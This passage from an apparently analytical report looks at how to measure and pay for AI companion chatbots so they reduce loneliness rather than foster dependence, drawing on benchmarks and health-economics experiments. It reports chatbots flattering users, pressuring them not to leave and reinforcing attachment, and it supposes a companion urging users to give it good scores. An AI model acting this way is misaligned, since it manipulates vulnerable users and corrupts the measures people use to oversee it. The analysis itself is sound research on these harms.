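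Asking people what they want introduces its own bias. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users about tweets the engagement algorithm had picked for them and the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political picks less than the newest political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations).

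The researchers then re-ranked the tweets shown to each user by what that user said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a real platform might do better. Still, a companion judged by what users say they want could learn to take the user's side in every quarrel.

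### Asking users for ratings

A thumbs-up button takes almost no effort to use and rewards replies that please people immediately. The easiest way to earn more approval is to flatter, as the GPT-4o episode showed. The ratings also leave out people who never press the button. A thumbs-down is more useful because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong.

A survey after randomly chosen conversations reaches a wider group but interrupts them. It rewards comfort, which is a large part of what people want from a companion. But early ratings can mislead. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones on a 100-point scale. Over the whole month, emotional conversations had no clear advantage in engagement, and people rated them 4.3 points less helpful. A company can also raise its score by changing the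 survey's wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that people rarely answer below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard.

Asking users again weeks later rewards benefits that last. It takes longer and costs more, because the company has to follow up with people. The company can also easily distort the results by surveying only current customers, which excludes those who left unhappy.

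Even honest long-run satisfaction ratings can rise with addiction. Suppose someone's mood is 60 out of 100 without a companion and 70 with one. After a year of heavy use and lost friendships, their mood is 45 without the companion and 65 with it. They are worse off either way, but the companion now seems to help by 20 points instead of 10, so they would truthfully rate it as more helpful than before.

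Wanting more AI companionship doesn't prove that it helps, either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who were sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship in future. Detecting the harm requires comparing users with similar people who didn't use the product.

### Measuring loneliness and contact with people

Many companions promise to relieve loneliness, which a questionnaire can measure. Kirk and colleagues used an eight-question version of the UCLA scale, which takes a minute or two to answer. The testing is expensive because detecting a small difference requires many people. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, although adjusting for starting scores reduces that number.

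A company could improve its results by recruiting people at their loneliest, since many would feel better anyway. A randomly chosen comparison group prevents this, but participants' answers can still be hard to interpret. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may disagree with the statement "I lack companionship" because they count the chatbot as company. That answer seems reasonable for Joan, but for Callum it could hide the loss of his friends.

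One measure is how much time users spend with other people, which would reveal Callum's loss. It rewards companions that encourage users to see friends and penalizes those that take up their evenings. Users could record this time in diaries, which are cheap but unreliable. Tracking their phones would be more exact but intrusive. The measure can also reward nagging, but a chatbot that keeps telling Joan to get out more would be useless to her. It counts an hour with a bully the same as an hour with a friend, and a company could raise its average by turning away housebound customers.

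### Measuring whether people can leave

Of these measures, an outsider can most easily check whether a chatbot lets people say goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did with a simulated user. But a company could pass this test by making the chatbot accept goodbyes plainly and then sending a plaintive notification an hour later, so the test has to cover notifications and the rest of the conversation too. Even then, it measures only how the product behaves, and a companion that passes could still leave people lonelier.

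A successful departure happens when a person stops using the companion because they no longer need it. Counting successful departures would give a companion credit for lasting relief, which lowers its score when it is judged on retention. A cancellation alone doesn't qualify, since bored customers cancel too. The company would have to contact former customers some months later to ask whether they are less lonely and whether they have moved to another app, and many won't reply.

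Rewarding departures also gives the company a reason to push people to leave. It would score best with customers who were about to recover anyway, and Joan would be counted as a failure however much the companion helped her.

Some people stop using a companion, do well for a while and return when something goes wrong. If a widower comes back on the anniversary of his wife's death, the product may be helping him. But Callum came back twice to an app he had deleted and wanted to be rid of. Returns are easy to count, but the count means little unless someone asks why people came back. A company rewarded for returns could send "we miss you" messages, and one penalized for them might make it hard for people in trouble to come back.

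### Two products that change places

Velvet and Porch are two invented companions. Velvet is flattering and romantic, and Porch is friendly but plain. Suppose 3,000 similar people are split into three groups of 1,000. One group starts using Velvet, one starts using Porch, and one uses neither. The figures are for six months after the start unless the table gives another time.

| Measure | Velvet | Porch | Better score |
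|---|---|---|---|
| Active on day 30 | 55% | 45% | Velvet |
| Thumbs-up, share of all ratings | 94% | 86% | Velvet |
| Satisfaction after a chat (0 to 100) | 82 | 74 | Velvet |
| Satisfaction among the 400 and 300 still using it | 78 | 75 | Velvet |
| Satisfaction among all 1,000 who started | 55 | 66 | Porch |
| Loneliness compared with non-users (0 to 100) | 1 point higher | 3 points lower | Porch |
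| Weekly hours with people compared with non-users | 1.5 fewer | 0.5 more | Porch |
| Goodbyes accepted without pressure | 60% | 98% | Porch |
| Left, less lonely and using no other companion | 50 people | 200 people | Porch |
| Left for a month or more, then returned | 180 people | 60 people | Unclear |

Velvet does better than Porch on every measure that a company can collect quickly from its current customers. But Porch has the higher satisfaction score once former users are included. Velvet's 600 former users gave it 40 on average, and Porch's 700 gave it 62.

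Suppose the company behind Porch starts rewarding its staff for successful departures. The chatbot begins telling everyone after three months that they are ready to stop, and another 150 people leave. Fifty of them were ready, but the other 100 become lonelier. The number of successful departures still rises from 200 to 250, because it excludes the people who left too soon. Only a measure that tracks everyone who started could show this harm.

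### Tests of how chatbots behave

Following people for months is slow, so researchers have also built tests that score a chatbot's replies. In a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance and used it to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update. A language model checks whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The test doesn't track users, so a model could pass while its users grew more dependent.

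In *INTIMA*, an outside test, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) measured whether chatbots reinforce companionship or set boundaries. They used Reddit posts about companionship to design 368 messages, such as one telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands. They sent these to four models, and another AI judged the replies. All four models reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries, and their boundaries weakened in the conversations where users seemed most vulnerable. However, the test counts follow-up questions meant to prolong a conversation as reinforcing companionship, and a lonely person might welcome some of those.

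Each INTIMA test consists of one message and one reply, but attachment usually builds gradually. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play four users who became steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. When the simulated user treated the chatbot as human, bonded with it and depended on it at the same time, six of eight models reinforced the relationship more than they did in ordinary conversations. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude models. A Grok model told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

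The size of these effects depends on the judge. The main judge was a Claude model, the same one that played the users, and the second was GPT-5.2. The two judges reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The first scored the worst model 7.1 times as high as the best, and the second only 2.4 times as high. But they ranked the eight models almost identically, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between models. Models from the same company tended to score alike whatever their size, which suggests that training choices matter.

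The broadest recent test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models avoided harmful behaviors in only 35% of conversations about emotional dependence, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 60%. The models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of conversations. They claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults.

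Those rates don't describe ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to persist. Expert reviewers judged that about 70% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. Each model's score for avoiding dependence is also based on only 72 conversations. A model that fails under pressure may behave well with most people, though someone in Callum's position might apply that kind of pressure.

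Other researchers are trying to improve the scoring. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores warmth and substance separately in English and Chinese conversations, because a single empathy score rewards flattery. Its simulated users confide more only if the chatbot earns their trust. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses INTIMA's measures but takes the majority verdict of three AI judges. Using more judges reduces the effect of random disagreement, but even if they all judge a behavior to be bad, that doesn't establish whether it harms anyone.

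### What companies say they optimize for

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ways a company can use a measure: to set company-wide goals, to set team targets over 6 to 12 months, to decide whether to launch a change, and to rank individual items. A company could truthfully say that it doesn't train its chatbot for engagement while still releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

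OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update covers two of these places, the training signals and the tests before launch. At the time, the company did not use its research on emotional reliance in release decisions. It promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when tests with users looked good. The emotional-reliance test followed within months, but readers can't tell from a published score how much weight managers give it relative to return visits.

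Anthropic has distinguished between expressing empathy and reinforcing dependence. Singh and colleagues built that distinction into their scoring, so outsiders can check whether Claude's behavior reflects it. Claude did better than its rivals in their test, though Claude Sonnet 5 still failed two-fifths of the conversations about dependence in ImpactBench.

The makers of dedicated companions have made claims that are harder to test. Replika advertises better mental well-being, but promising a result doesn't show how the company chooses between versions of its chatbot. Neither does the remark by Character.AI's co-founder about billions of lonely people. Chai was more open, and its published experiment leaves little doubt that it was optimizing for engagement and retention in 2023.

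INTIMA, CoMPASS and ImpactBench all tested general-purpose models and left out apps such as Replika and Character.AI. The goodbye study by De Freitas and colleagues shows that outsiders can test those apps too. But an auditor can't tell from replies alone what a company rewarded. To verify a company's claim about what it rewarded, the auditor would need the training signals and the test results managers saw when they picked a version.

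Passing a test may also be weak evidence of how a companion behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests of emotional reliance.

### A workable set of measures

For a product that promises to relieve loneliness, the main measure should be the change in users' loneliness after several months, compared with similar people who didn't get the product. The comparison should include everyone who started, because dropping those who left would favor Velvet. Users don't have to leave to count as successes, so Joan can count as one for as long as the companion helps her. Small companies may have too few users to detect a modest effect, but they could pool their studies.

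The second measure should be a limit on dependence. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Joan would meet that definition on intensity alone. A better test would count only people who have tried and failed to cut down, and who have also lost sleep, work or friendships because of their use.

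This has to be a limit because an average can hide severe harm to a few people. If a new version made the vulnerable 1% in the earlier example lonelier by one standard deviation and everyone else less lonely by 0.02 standard deviations, the average would still improve slightly, and a company judged only on the average would release it. With a limit, the company would have to reject any version that pushed the share of dependent users too far above the share in a comparison group. Where to set the limit is a moral judgment, but the measurement is feasible. About 2,300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

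A company could try to stay under the limit by banning its heaviest users, but following everyone who started using the companion deals with that. It could also ask vague questions, and having outsiders write the questions and collect the answers would reduce that problem.

Engagement should play no part in training the chatbot or choosing which version to release, but it can still help diagnose problems. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest offering people a break. If most carry on afterwards, they probably still wanted the conversation. If many leave immediately, the product may have been keeping them there after they wanted to stop. Companies can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. Minimizing the difference would be a poor goal in itself, since it falls to zero if nobody uses the product.

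Heavy use can be a reason to ask questions, but it shouldn't count against a product or a person. The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* likewise don't treat long, intensive conversations as a sign of dependency without other evidence.

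## Which ways of paying weaken the incentive to keep users attached?

Porch, the plainer of the two invented companions, left people less lonely than Velvet did. But fewer of its users stayed, so it would probably earn less from monthly subscriptions. A company that measures whether its chatbot makes users less lonely can therefore lose money by acting on the results, unless it is paid in some other way.

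### Changing only the payment

When doctors' pay changes in real life, their patients or workload often change too, but a laboratory experiment can change the payment alone. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked 42 medical students to play doctors. Each student treated 15 imaginary patients and chose between 0 and 10 services for each. An on-screen table listed the student's profit and the patient's benefit for every choice. The best number of services for a patient was three, five or seven, depending on the patient, and averaged five. The researchers converted the patients' benefits into money and donated it to a charity for cataract operations, so choices that helped the imaginary patients also helped real ones.

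Students who were paid per service provided an average of 6.6 services, while those who were paid a fixed amount per patient provided 4.4. Most compromised between their own profit and the patient's benefit. Only 8% of choices earned the largest possible profit, and 6 of the 42 students always chose the amount that was best for the patient.

Patients who needed three services got about six when students earned fees and about three when they earned a fixed payment. Patients who needed seven got 7.2 with fees and 5.5 with a fixed payment. The fixed payment therefore worked better than fees for patients who needed little care and worse for those who needed a lot. If companions are similar, someone like Joan, who benefits from long conversations every evening, has the most to lose from a fixed payment.

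In *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians*, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with 213 students and added payments that combined a fixed amount with a smaller fee. They set the amounts so that the largest possible profit was always the same. The best number of services again averaged five, and the best possible average benefit was 10.3.

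| Fixed payment per patient | Fee per service | Average services | Average benefit to patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 3.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| 6.4 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| 8.4 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |

The two middle combinations worked best because their fees were close to what a service cost the student. Each service cost more than the one before, and services around the fifth cost about 1.0 each. With a fee of 0.8 or 1.2, students had little to gain by giving an average patient too many or too few services. But no single fee was right for every patient, because the matching fee would have been about 0.6 for those who needed three services and 1.4 for those who needed seven.

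People can also treat customers differently depending on how they are paid for each one. In *Custom-made health-care*, Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020) gave 23 students some patients who brought in fees and others who brought in a fixed payment. The students provided more than twice as many services to the patients who brought in fees. By this logic, a companion company with a well-designed contract for some users might still try to prolong conversations with those who see ads.

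The participants were students playing for small sums, although *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes* (Reif, Hafner and Seebauer, 2020) found that practicing doctors behaved much like students in a medically framed experiment. More importantly, the students could see on the screen exactly what was best for each patient, while a companion company has no such information about its users and may not have tried to gather it.

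### A fee that only covers the cost

The earlier model of doctor visits shows why a mix can work. The doctor recommends

*q* = 6 + *m*/(20*a*)

visits, where *m* is the profit on one more visit and *a* is how much the doctor cares about the patient. If *m* is zero, any doctor who cares at all recommends the six visits that are best for the patient. This is useful because an insurer can't see how much a doctor cares.

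Suppose the insurer pays $320 per patient plus $40 for each visit, which is what a visit costs the doctor. The doctor makes $320 whatever the number of visits, so the doctor has no financial reason to recommend more or fewer than six. With the original fee of $80 a visit, the doctor with *a* = 1 recommended eight visits and also made $320. The doctor therefore loses nothing from the change, the patient gains $40 of benefit, and the insurer pays $560 instead of $640.

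The insurer has to know the cost, though. If a visit really costs $30, the $40 fee leaves a profit of $10. A doctor with *a* = 0.5 then recommends seven visits, which is a small error, but one with *a* = 0.1 recommends eleven. A mixed payment therefore works well for providers who care about their clients, even if the fee is slightly wrong, but is much less reliable for a company that cares very little.

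### Messages and months

In the visit model, only one quantity has to be right. A companion company can profit from both longer conversations and more months of use, so a payment design can remove one incentive while leaving the other.

| Design | What one more message earns | What one more month of use earns | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid messages | Its price, minus computing | A month of paid messages | Quarrels and cliffhangers that take many messages to resolve |
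| Advertising | A fraction of a cent, if it leads to another ad | A month of ads | Constant notifications; product tips from a trusted "friend" |
| Unlimited subscription | Nothing, and it costs computing | The monthly fee | Making it painful or difficult to cancel |
| Fixed fee from an insurer or health service | Nothing, and it costs computing | Nothing, if the fee doesn't depend on continued use | Neglect; signing up people who need little |
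| Outcome-based payment | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless it improves the result | Choosing easy clients; inflating scores |
| One-off price | Nothing, and it costs computing | Nothing | Exaggerated promises; neglect or closure after the sale |
| Non-profit or public provision | Nothing | Nothing directly, though funders may count users | Prolonging use to justify a budget; rationing |

A company that charges for messages could sell them at the cost of computing and earn its money elsewhere, so it would make no profit on each one. Users who talk a lot would still pay more, which gives them a reason to stop that a flat subscription doesn't, but it also means people like Joan would pay the most.

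The incentive created by advertising depends largely on what triggers an ad. HiWaifu shows one whenever a user opens a chat, so it earns more from ten short visits than from one long one, and more from a notification that brings someone back than from a reply that keeps them chatting. An app that showed an ad after every twenty messages would instead have an incentive to prolong each chat.

ChatGPT is the largest test of advertising in a chatbot so far. Before its ads began in February 2026, OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. If the company keeps to this, a conversation about loneliness earns no ad income directly, but it may still earn some indirectly, because a person who confides in ChatGPT may also ask it about holidays or headphones.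 Outsiders can check the rule about sensitive topics fairly easily by looking at where ads appear, but they can't see whether managers prefer versions of the chatbot that people use for longer.

### Subscribers who rarely come

An unlimited subscription rewards a company for keeping people subscribed, but attachment is only one way to do that. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Over their whole membership, they paid about $1,400 and could have saved about $600.

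Gym members had expected to go 9.5 times a month. They were also slow to cancel, waiting an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit, which at $70 or more a month meant paying over $160 without going. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual contracts expired unless members renewed them. Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people were overconfident that they would exercise and that they would get around to canceling.

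Other subscription companies benefit from customers who don't get around to canceling. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card records to show that cancellations were much higher in months when a card was replaced and subscribers had to renew actively. They estimate that inattention and the trouble of canceling roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of initial subscribers.

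A subscriber who has forgotten about the app is ideal for a companion company, because they pay $10 a month and use almost no computing. This is unfair to the subscriber, but it hardly makes them dependent. A long subscription is also poor evidence of attachment, because someone who has paid for a year may have talked to the companion every night or may not have opened the app in months.

People tend to exercise less than they planned because it takes effort now and the benefits come later, but they may talk to a companion more than they planned because it is easy and comforting. Companion subscribers therefore seem more likely to resemble gym members in delaying cancellation than in overestimating how much they will use the service.

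Lawmakers could require subscriptions to expire unless people renew them. That would save forgetful customers money, but companion AI companies would then have to make users want to renew. They could do that by improving the product or by having the companion say it dreads the renewal date. The rule would therefore work better with a ban on emotional appeals to stay.

### Payments that don't stop when the user leaves

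A fixed fee from an insurer or health service removes the incentive to keep users attached only if the company receives the same amount whether or not they keep using the product. If an insurer pays $10 a month for each active user, the company loses income when someone recovers and leaves, just as it would with an ordinary subscription. The insurer could avoid this by, for example, paying one fee for the whole year.

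The next table compares a user who recovers and leaves after 3 months with one who stays for 12 months without getting better. Each user sends 500 messages a month and costs the company $2 a month in computing. The prices are invented.

| Design | Revenue from the user who recovers | Revenue from the user who stays | What the company gains if the user stays, after computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid messages, 2 cents each | $30 | $120 | $72 |
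| Subscription, $10 a month | $30 | $120 | $72 |
| Fixed fee, $60 for the year | $60 | $60 | −$18 |
| Outcome-based: $30 at the start, $60 if less lonely at month 12 | $90 | $30 | −$78 |

With a fixed annual fee, the company does slightly better when the user leaves early. But it earns the same $60 if the user gives up in month 3 because the chatbot is dull, so it has little reason to make the chatbot good. The equivalent among dentists is accepting clients and then not treating them properly, which Birch (2015) calls "supervised neglect" in *Paying for prevention in clinical practice*.

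A mixed payment partly fixes this. Suppose the insurer pays $50 at the start and $2 for each month of use, and the $2 just covers computing costs. The company keeps $50 whether the user stays for 3 months or 12, so it no longer gains from keeping people or driving them away. But it doesn't gain from helping them either, so users would depend on the staff's good intentions and beliefs. The Dutch institutions had secure budgets and salaried therapists, and they still gave longer treatment when they had time to spare.

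Dentistry offers some evidence that fixed payments encourage prevention. Dentists who are paid for fillings lose future work when they prevent decay, much as a companion AI company loses subscribers when it helps them make friends. Birch describes a three-year British study in which some dentists moved from fees to a fixed payment for each child. Compared with dentists who stayed on fees, they filled and extracted fewer teeth and gave preventive advice to a larger share of the children they treated. They also filled decayed teeth later, though reviewers found no sign that the delay harmed the children's dental health. Not all the differences were statistically clear, and some of the communities had differed before the study began.

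Birch adds that being able to change dentists easily protects patients from neglect, because a dentist on fixed payments loses the payment when a patient leaves. Companion users would have similar protection if they could take their chat history and character to another company. But losing the fee when a user switches would again give a company a reason to make leaving hard. An insurer could ease this conflict by letting people switch companies while still paying a company in full for users who stop using companions altogether.

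Fixed payments also encourage providers to avoid expensive clients. In *Physician payment methods*, Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen (2014) describe how doctors on fixed payments gain by accepting healthy patients and turning away or referring sicker ones. Insurers can respond by paying more for people likely to need more care. For companion AI, that would mean a higher fee for a housebound user.

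A one-off price paid by the user removes the company's reward for extra messages and extra months of use. It resembles the fixed price in Ichihashi and Kim's model, under which companies had no reason to make their services addictive. But a chatbot costs money to run every month, so a company that has already been paid gains by switching to a cheaper AI model, selling an upgrade or closing the service, which could be very hard on attached users. A one-off price makes more sense for a companion that runs on the user's own phone or computer, because the company then has no computing costs after the sale.

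A non-profit or public provider has no shareholders who profit from long use, but it still needs funding. If a funder judges a public companion by its number of active users, the staff have almost the same incentive as a company that sells ads. A fixed budget creates the opposite risk, that the service will discourage use, because every conversation uses money it could spend elsewhere.

### Paying for results

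Birch mentions that, around 1900, the physician to the royal court of Siam earned a fixed fee for every day that the royal family was well. A companion company paid on similar terms would earn money for each month that a person was not lonely. It would earn as much from Joan, who is content as long as she has her companion, as from someone who recovers and leaves.

England tried to introduce payment for results in its talking therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression. According to NHS England's *Paying for quality and outcomes*, a national pricing rule for 2017 to 2019 required new payment models based on outcomes. Services would receive a basic price for treatment plus an outcomes payment based on ten measures. Half of the outcomes payment would depend on patients' clinical improvement, and the rest on measures such as satisfaction, employment and how well the service reached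 older people and ethnic minorities.

In practice, very little money depended on whether patients got better. NHS England (2018) reports that the outcomes payment in Birmingham was only 5% of the total. Under the national weights, clinical improvement would have decided 2.5% of a provider's income. The local health authority wanted reliable data before it linked money to any measure, and the measures it listed as having good data were about who entered treatment rather than how they fared.

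Greater Manchester only reported outcomes. NHS Greater Manchester explained in its reply to a freedom of information request, *NHS Talking Therapies service providers within a Clinical Commissioning Group region* (2025), that the national requirement "was relaxed". Local authorities there could use the outcome measures without attaching payments to them. Two areas can't show how the policy went everywhere, but they suggest that payment for results is much easier to announce than to carry out. One likely difficulty is that a service with poor results may need more money to improve. When the government's guidance on such contracts came out, the health service magazine HSJ reported a warning that withholding payments from struggling providers could create an "adversarial relationship".

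The choice of measure also affects which patients it pays a provider to treat. Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023), in *Incentives in Healthcare Systems*, compared several definitions of success using about 7,000 cases from one English service between 2009 and 2012, before the payment rule. Under the service's recovery rule, a patient had to finish below a threshold on questionnaires for both depression and anxiety. Someone whose depression score fell from 10 to 9 could count as recovered, while someone whose score fell from 21 to 11 could not. A second rule required a large enough improvement on both questionnaires, whatever the final scores.

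| Depression at the start | Success under the recovery rule | Success under the improvement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Severe | 22.9% | 40.6% |

If a payer gave $60 for each success, a provider would receive about $37 for an average patient with mild depression under the recovery rule and $13 under the improvement rule. For an average patient with severe depression, it would receive $14 and $24, respectively. To maximize its income, a provider would look for mild cases under the recovery rule and severe cases under the improvement rule. People on long-term sick leave were also less likely to recover than people in work (29% against 46%), so a companion company paid for recoveries might prefer not to enroll Joan. The records show that these rules would reward the service for selecting patients in this way, but not that it did so.

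England's national targets now include both kinds of success. According to NHS Providers, which represents health service organizations, 53% of patients should reach "reliable recovery" and 71% "reliable improvement" by 2028/29. Using both measures makes it harder to do well by favoring one type of patient. However, these targets apply to the whole service and don't set a price for each success.

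Providers can also improve the scores without helping the patients. Reif and colleagues cite growing evidence that doctors exaggerate how ill their patients are when a worse diagnosis brings a larger payment. A companion company could similarly inflate a user's starting loneliness score by first measuring it on the night of a breakup. Its chatbot could also tell a fond user that a good score would help it, a method doctors lack. To prevent this, someone other than the company has to ask users about their loneliness, both at the start and at the end.

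Even when loneliness is measured accurately, paying for each user who improves can reward a company for improvement it didn't cause. Suppose that after a year, 40% of lonely people would be less lonely without the companion and 50% would be with it. At $60 for each person who improves, the company earns an average of $30 per user, but $24 of that is for people who would have improved anyway. The payer could instead offer $300 for each additional person who improves, compared with a randomly chosen group who didn't get the companion. The company would still earn $30 per user, because 10 more people in every 100 improved, but it would gain nothing by signing up people who were about to recover.

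Germany and the United States are also linking payment for digital care to results. German doctors can prescribe approved health apps, which public insurers pay for. An app can enter the scheme provisionally while its maker gathers evidence of a benefit, and insurers have complained about paying high prices for apps that have yet to show one. A 2024 law requires that, from 2026, at least a fifth of the price depend on performance. The performance measures include how long and how often patients use the app, as well as their satisfaction and health. Measuring use makes sense for an exercise program that patients tend to abandon, but in a contract for a companion it would reward heavy use, which the contract should discourage.

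Medicare's ACCESS model, which began in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years, pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Providers receive regular payments but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients meet health targets. The model is too new to show whether paying this way improves patients' health or leads providers to choose patients who are easier to treat. It pays health care providers to treat diagnosed conditions, which do not include loneliness.

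Bonuses may also lose their effect. Rudmik and colleagues describe British schemes that paid family doctors for meeting quality targets. Quality improved faster at first, but in one study the improvement slowed once doctors had met the targets. Doctors may also neglect whatever a scheme doesn't reward. A companion company paid only for lower loneliness scores would have no financial reason to worry about a user's sleep.

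### A contract that treats Joan and Callum differently

Subscriptions, fixed fees and one-off prices all remove the reward for longer conversations, but only payments that don't depend on continued use remove the reward for keeping users. Outcome-based payment is the only kind that makes a user's recovery profitable in itself, but it is also the easiest to distort, which suggests combining it with other forms of payment.

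Suppose a health service pays $30 when someone starts using a companion, $2 for each month of use to cover computing, and $60 if the person is less lonely after a year. After computing costs, the company makes $90 from a user who recovers and leaves in month 3, and the same from Joan, who uses the companion all year and is less lonely because of it. It makes $30 from Callum, who uses it all year and is no less lonely. An ordinary subscription would earn the company the same from Joan and Callum, and much less from the user who left in month 3.

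Few companion users could have such a contract at present, because most pay for the product themselves or use it for free, and health services rarely pay for companionship. A company could offer its own customers a refund if they were no less lonely after a year, but it would have a reason to persuade them that they were less lonely. Such a contract would be even harder to apply to general chatbots, because one subscription covers every use. For these products, removing usage targets from staff bonuses and release decisions may be more practical than changing what customers pay.

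Even under the combined contract, the health service would pay the extra $60 for Callum if he counted his companion as company and reported being less lonely. It would have to measure his dependence as well to avoid paying for it.

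## What data could show that a product creates dependence?

A health service that wanted to withhold payment for Callum would need evidence that the companion had caused his dependence. A questionnaire could show that he is dependent, but he might have become just as dependent on something else after his breakup. To show that a product creates dependence, researchers have to change something about it, or find a time when the company did, and measure what happens to users. Health economists have several ways of doing this without knowing what any doctor believed, and most would work for chatbots.

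### When the company's income changes

The studies of Medicare fees compared what doctors did before and after a change in price. Researchers could start with a companion app that replaced paid messages with a flat subscription. They would test the chatbot's old and new versions with the same scripted users, and count its pleas to stay, its cliffhangers and its invitations to come back. If the way the app charges affects how the chatbot behaves, tactics that prolong a conversation should become rarer, because extra messages no longer earn anything. Tactics that bring people back the next week should not become rarer.

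Researchers would need to compare releases over many months, because a company has to retrain its model or choose a new version to respond to a change in payment, while a doctor can respond to a new fee at the next appointment. If the tactics stayed the same through several releases, payment probably wasn't driving them. If they changed as predicted, payment matters, but users may not have been misled.

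As with doctors, a loss of income is a better test. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions since 2023 when a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. In one, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025. This gave the company a reason to get more income from its remaining customers, as obstetricians have when births fall. If its chatbots became clingier with adults afterwards, that would suggest the company was inducing dependence. But it was also under legal pressure to be more careful, so if nothing changed, the two pressures may have canceled out.

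Researchers would need to check whether their method detects an effect even where one is implausible. Dranove and Wehner did this with a standard test of whether doctors create demand for their own services, and found that more obstetricians apparently led to more births. For a chatbot, researchers could add a scripted user who only wants recipes. If the chatbot warms as much toward this user as toward a lonely one, the company has probably changed the chatbot's general style.

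Testing the versions directly is important because users' impressions can be wrong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, many users called its successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

### Telling users how the company tuned the chatbot

In the Chinese study of antibiotics, actors who showed some knowledge got fewer prescriptions. To test whether knowledge also protects companion users, researchers could give a random half of them a note saying that the company chose this version of the chatbot because people returned to it more often, with examples of how it holds their attention. The other half would get an equally long note on a neutral topic, such as which languages the chatbot can use. If the informed users then talk to it less, the other group is probably using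 it more than they would if they had the same information.

Users who read the note about the company's motives might also talk to the companion less because they are annoyed with the company, even if every conversation was helping them. To test this, a third group could read about the effects of long use, with no mention of those motives. If only the note about motives reduces use, annoyance is the more likely explanation.

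If informed users talk to the companion as much as before, that is evidence against inducement only if they can stop. Callum might read the note, agree with it and open the app anyway. Researchers should also ask people how much they want to use the companion. If informed users neither cut down nor want to, it's hard to argue that ignorance caused their use.

Another option is to study engineers who tune chatbots, since they have inside knowledge, as the mothers who were doctors did. If a new release increases use among the public but not among engineers who previously had similar habits, the engineers' knowledge may be protecting them. If use rises equally in both groups, the release may simply be a better product.

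### Emotional appeals near a message limit

Dutch therapists' treatments clustered just past the points where the fee went up. A companion's daily limit on free messages is a similar threshold, because a user who reaches it in the middle of something gripping may pay to continue. If the limit is 50 messages, researchers could measure how often the chatbot's reply at each position from 1 to 50 contains an emotional appeal or an unfinished story. If the rate is 4% at most positions but 10% in the last five, these replies are clustering where they are most likely to sell a subscription.

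Conversations may become more emotional as they go on, so researchers should compare free users with subscribers who have no limit. A smooth rise in both groups would count against inducement. The most convincing evidence for inducement would be a spike in emotion that moves when the company moves the limit. Do and colleagues found seven such changes, in which companies restricted how much of their conversations people could use or keep, five of them for commercial reasons.

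Even a smooth curve wouldn't completely rule out that the chatbot creates dependence, because the therapists knew how many minutes they had recorded, but a language model may have no information about how many messages a user has left, so its pleas may come at any time. Outsiders can run this test with scripted users on free and paid accounts, much as De Freitas and colleagues tested goodbyes.

### Companions that recommend themselves

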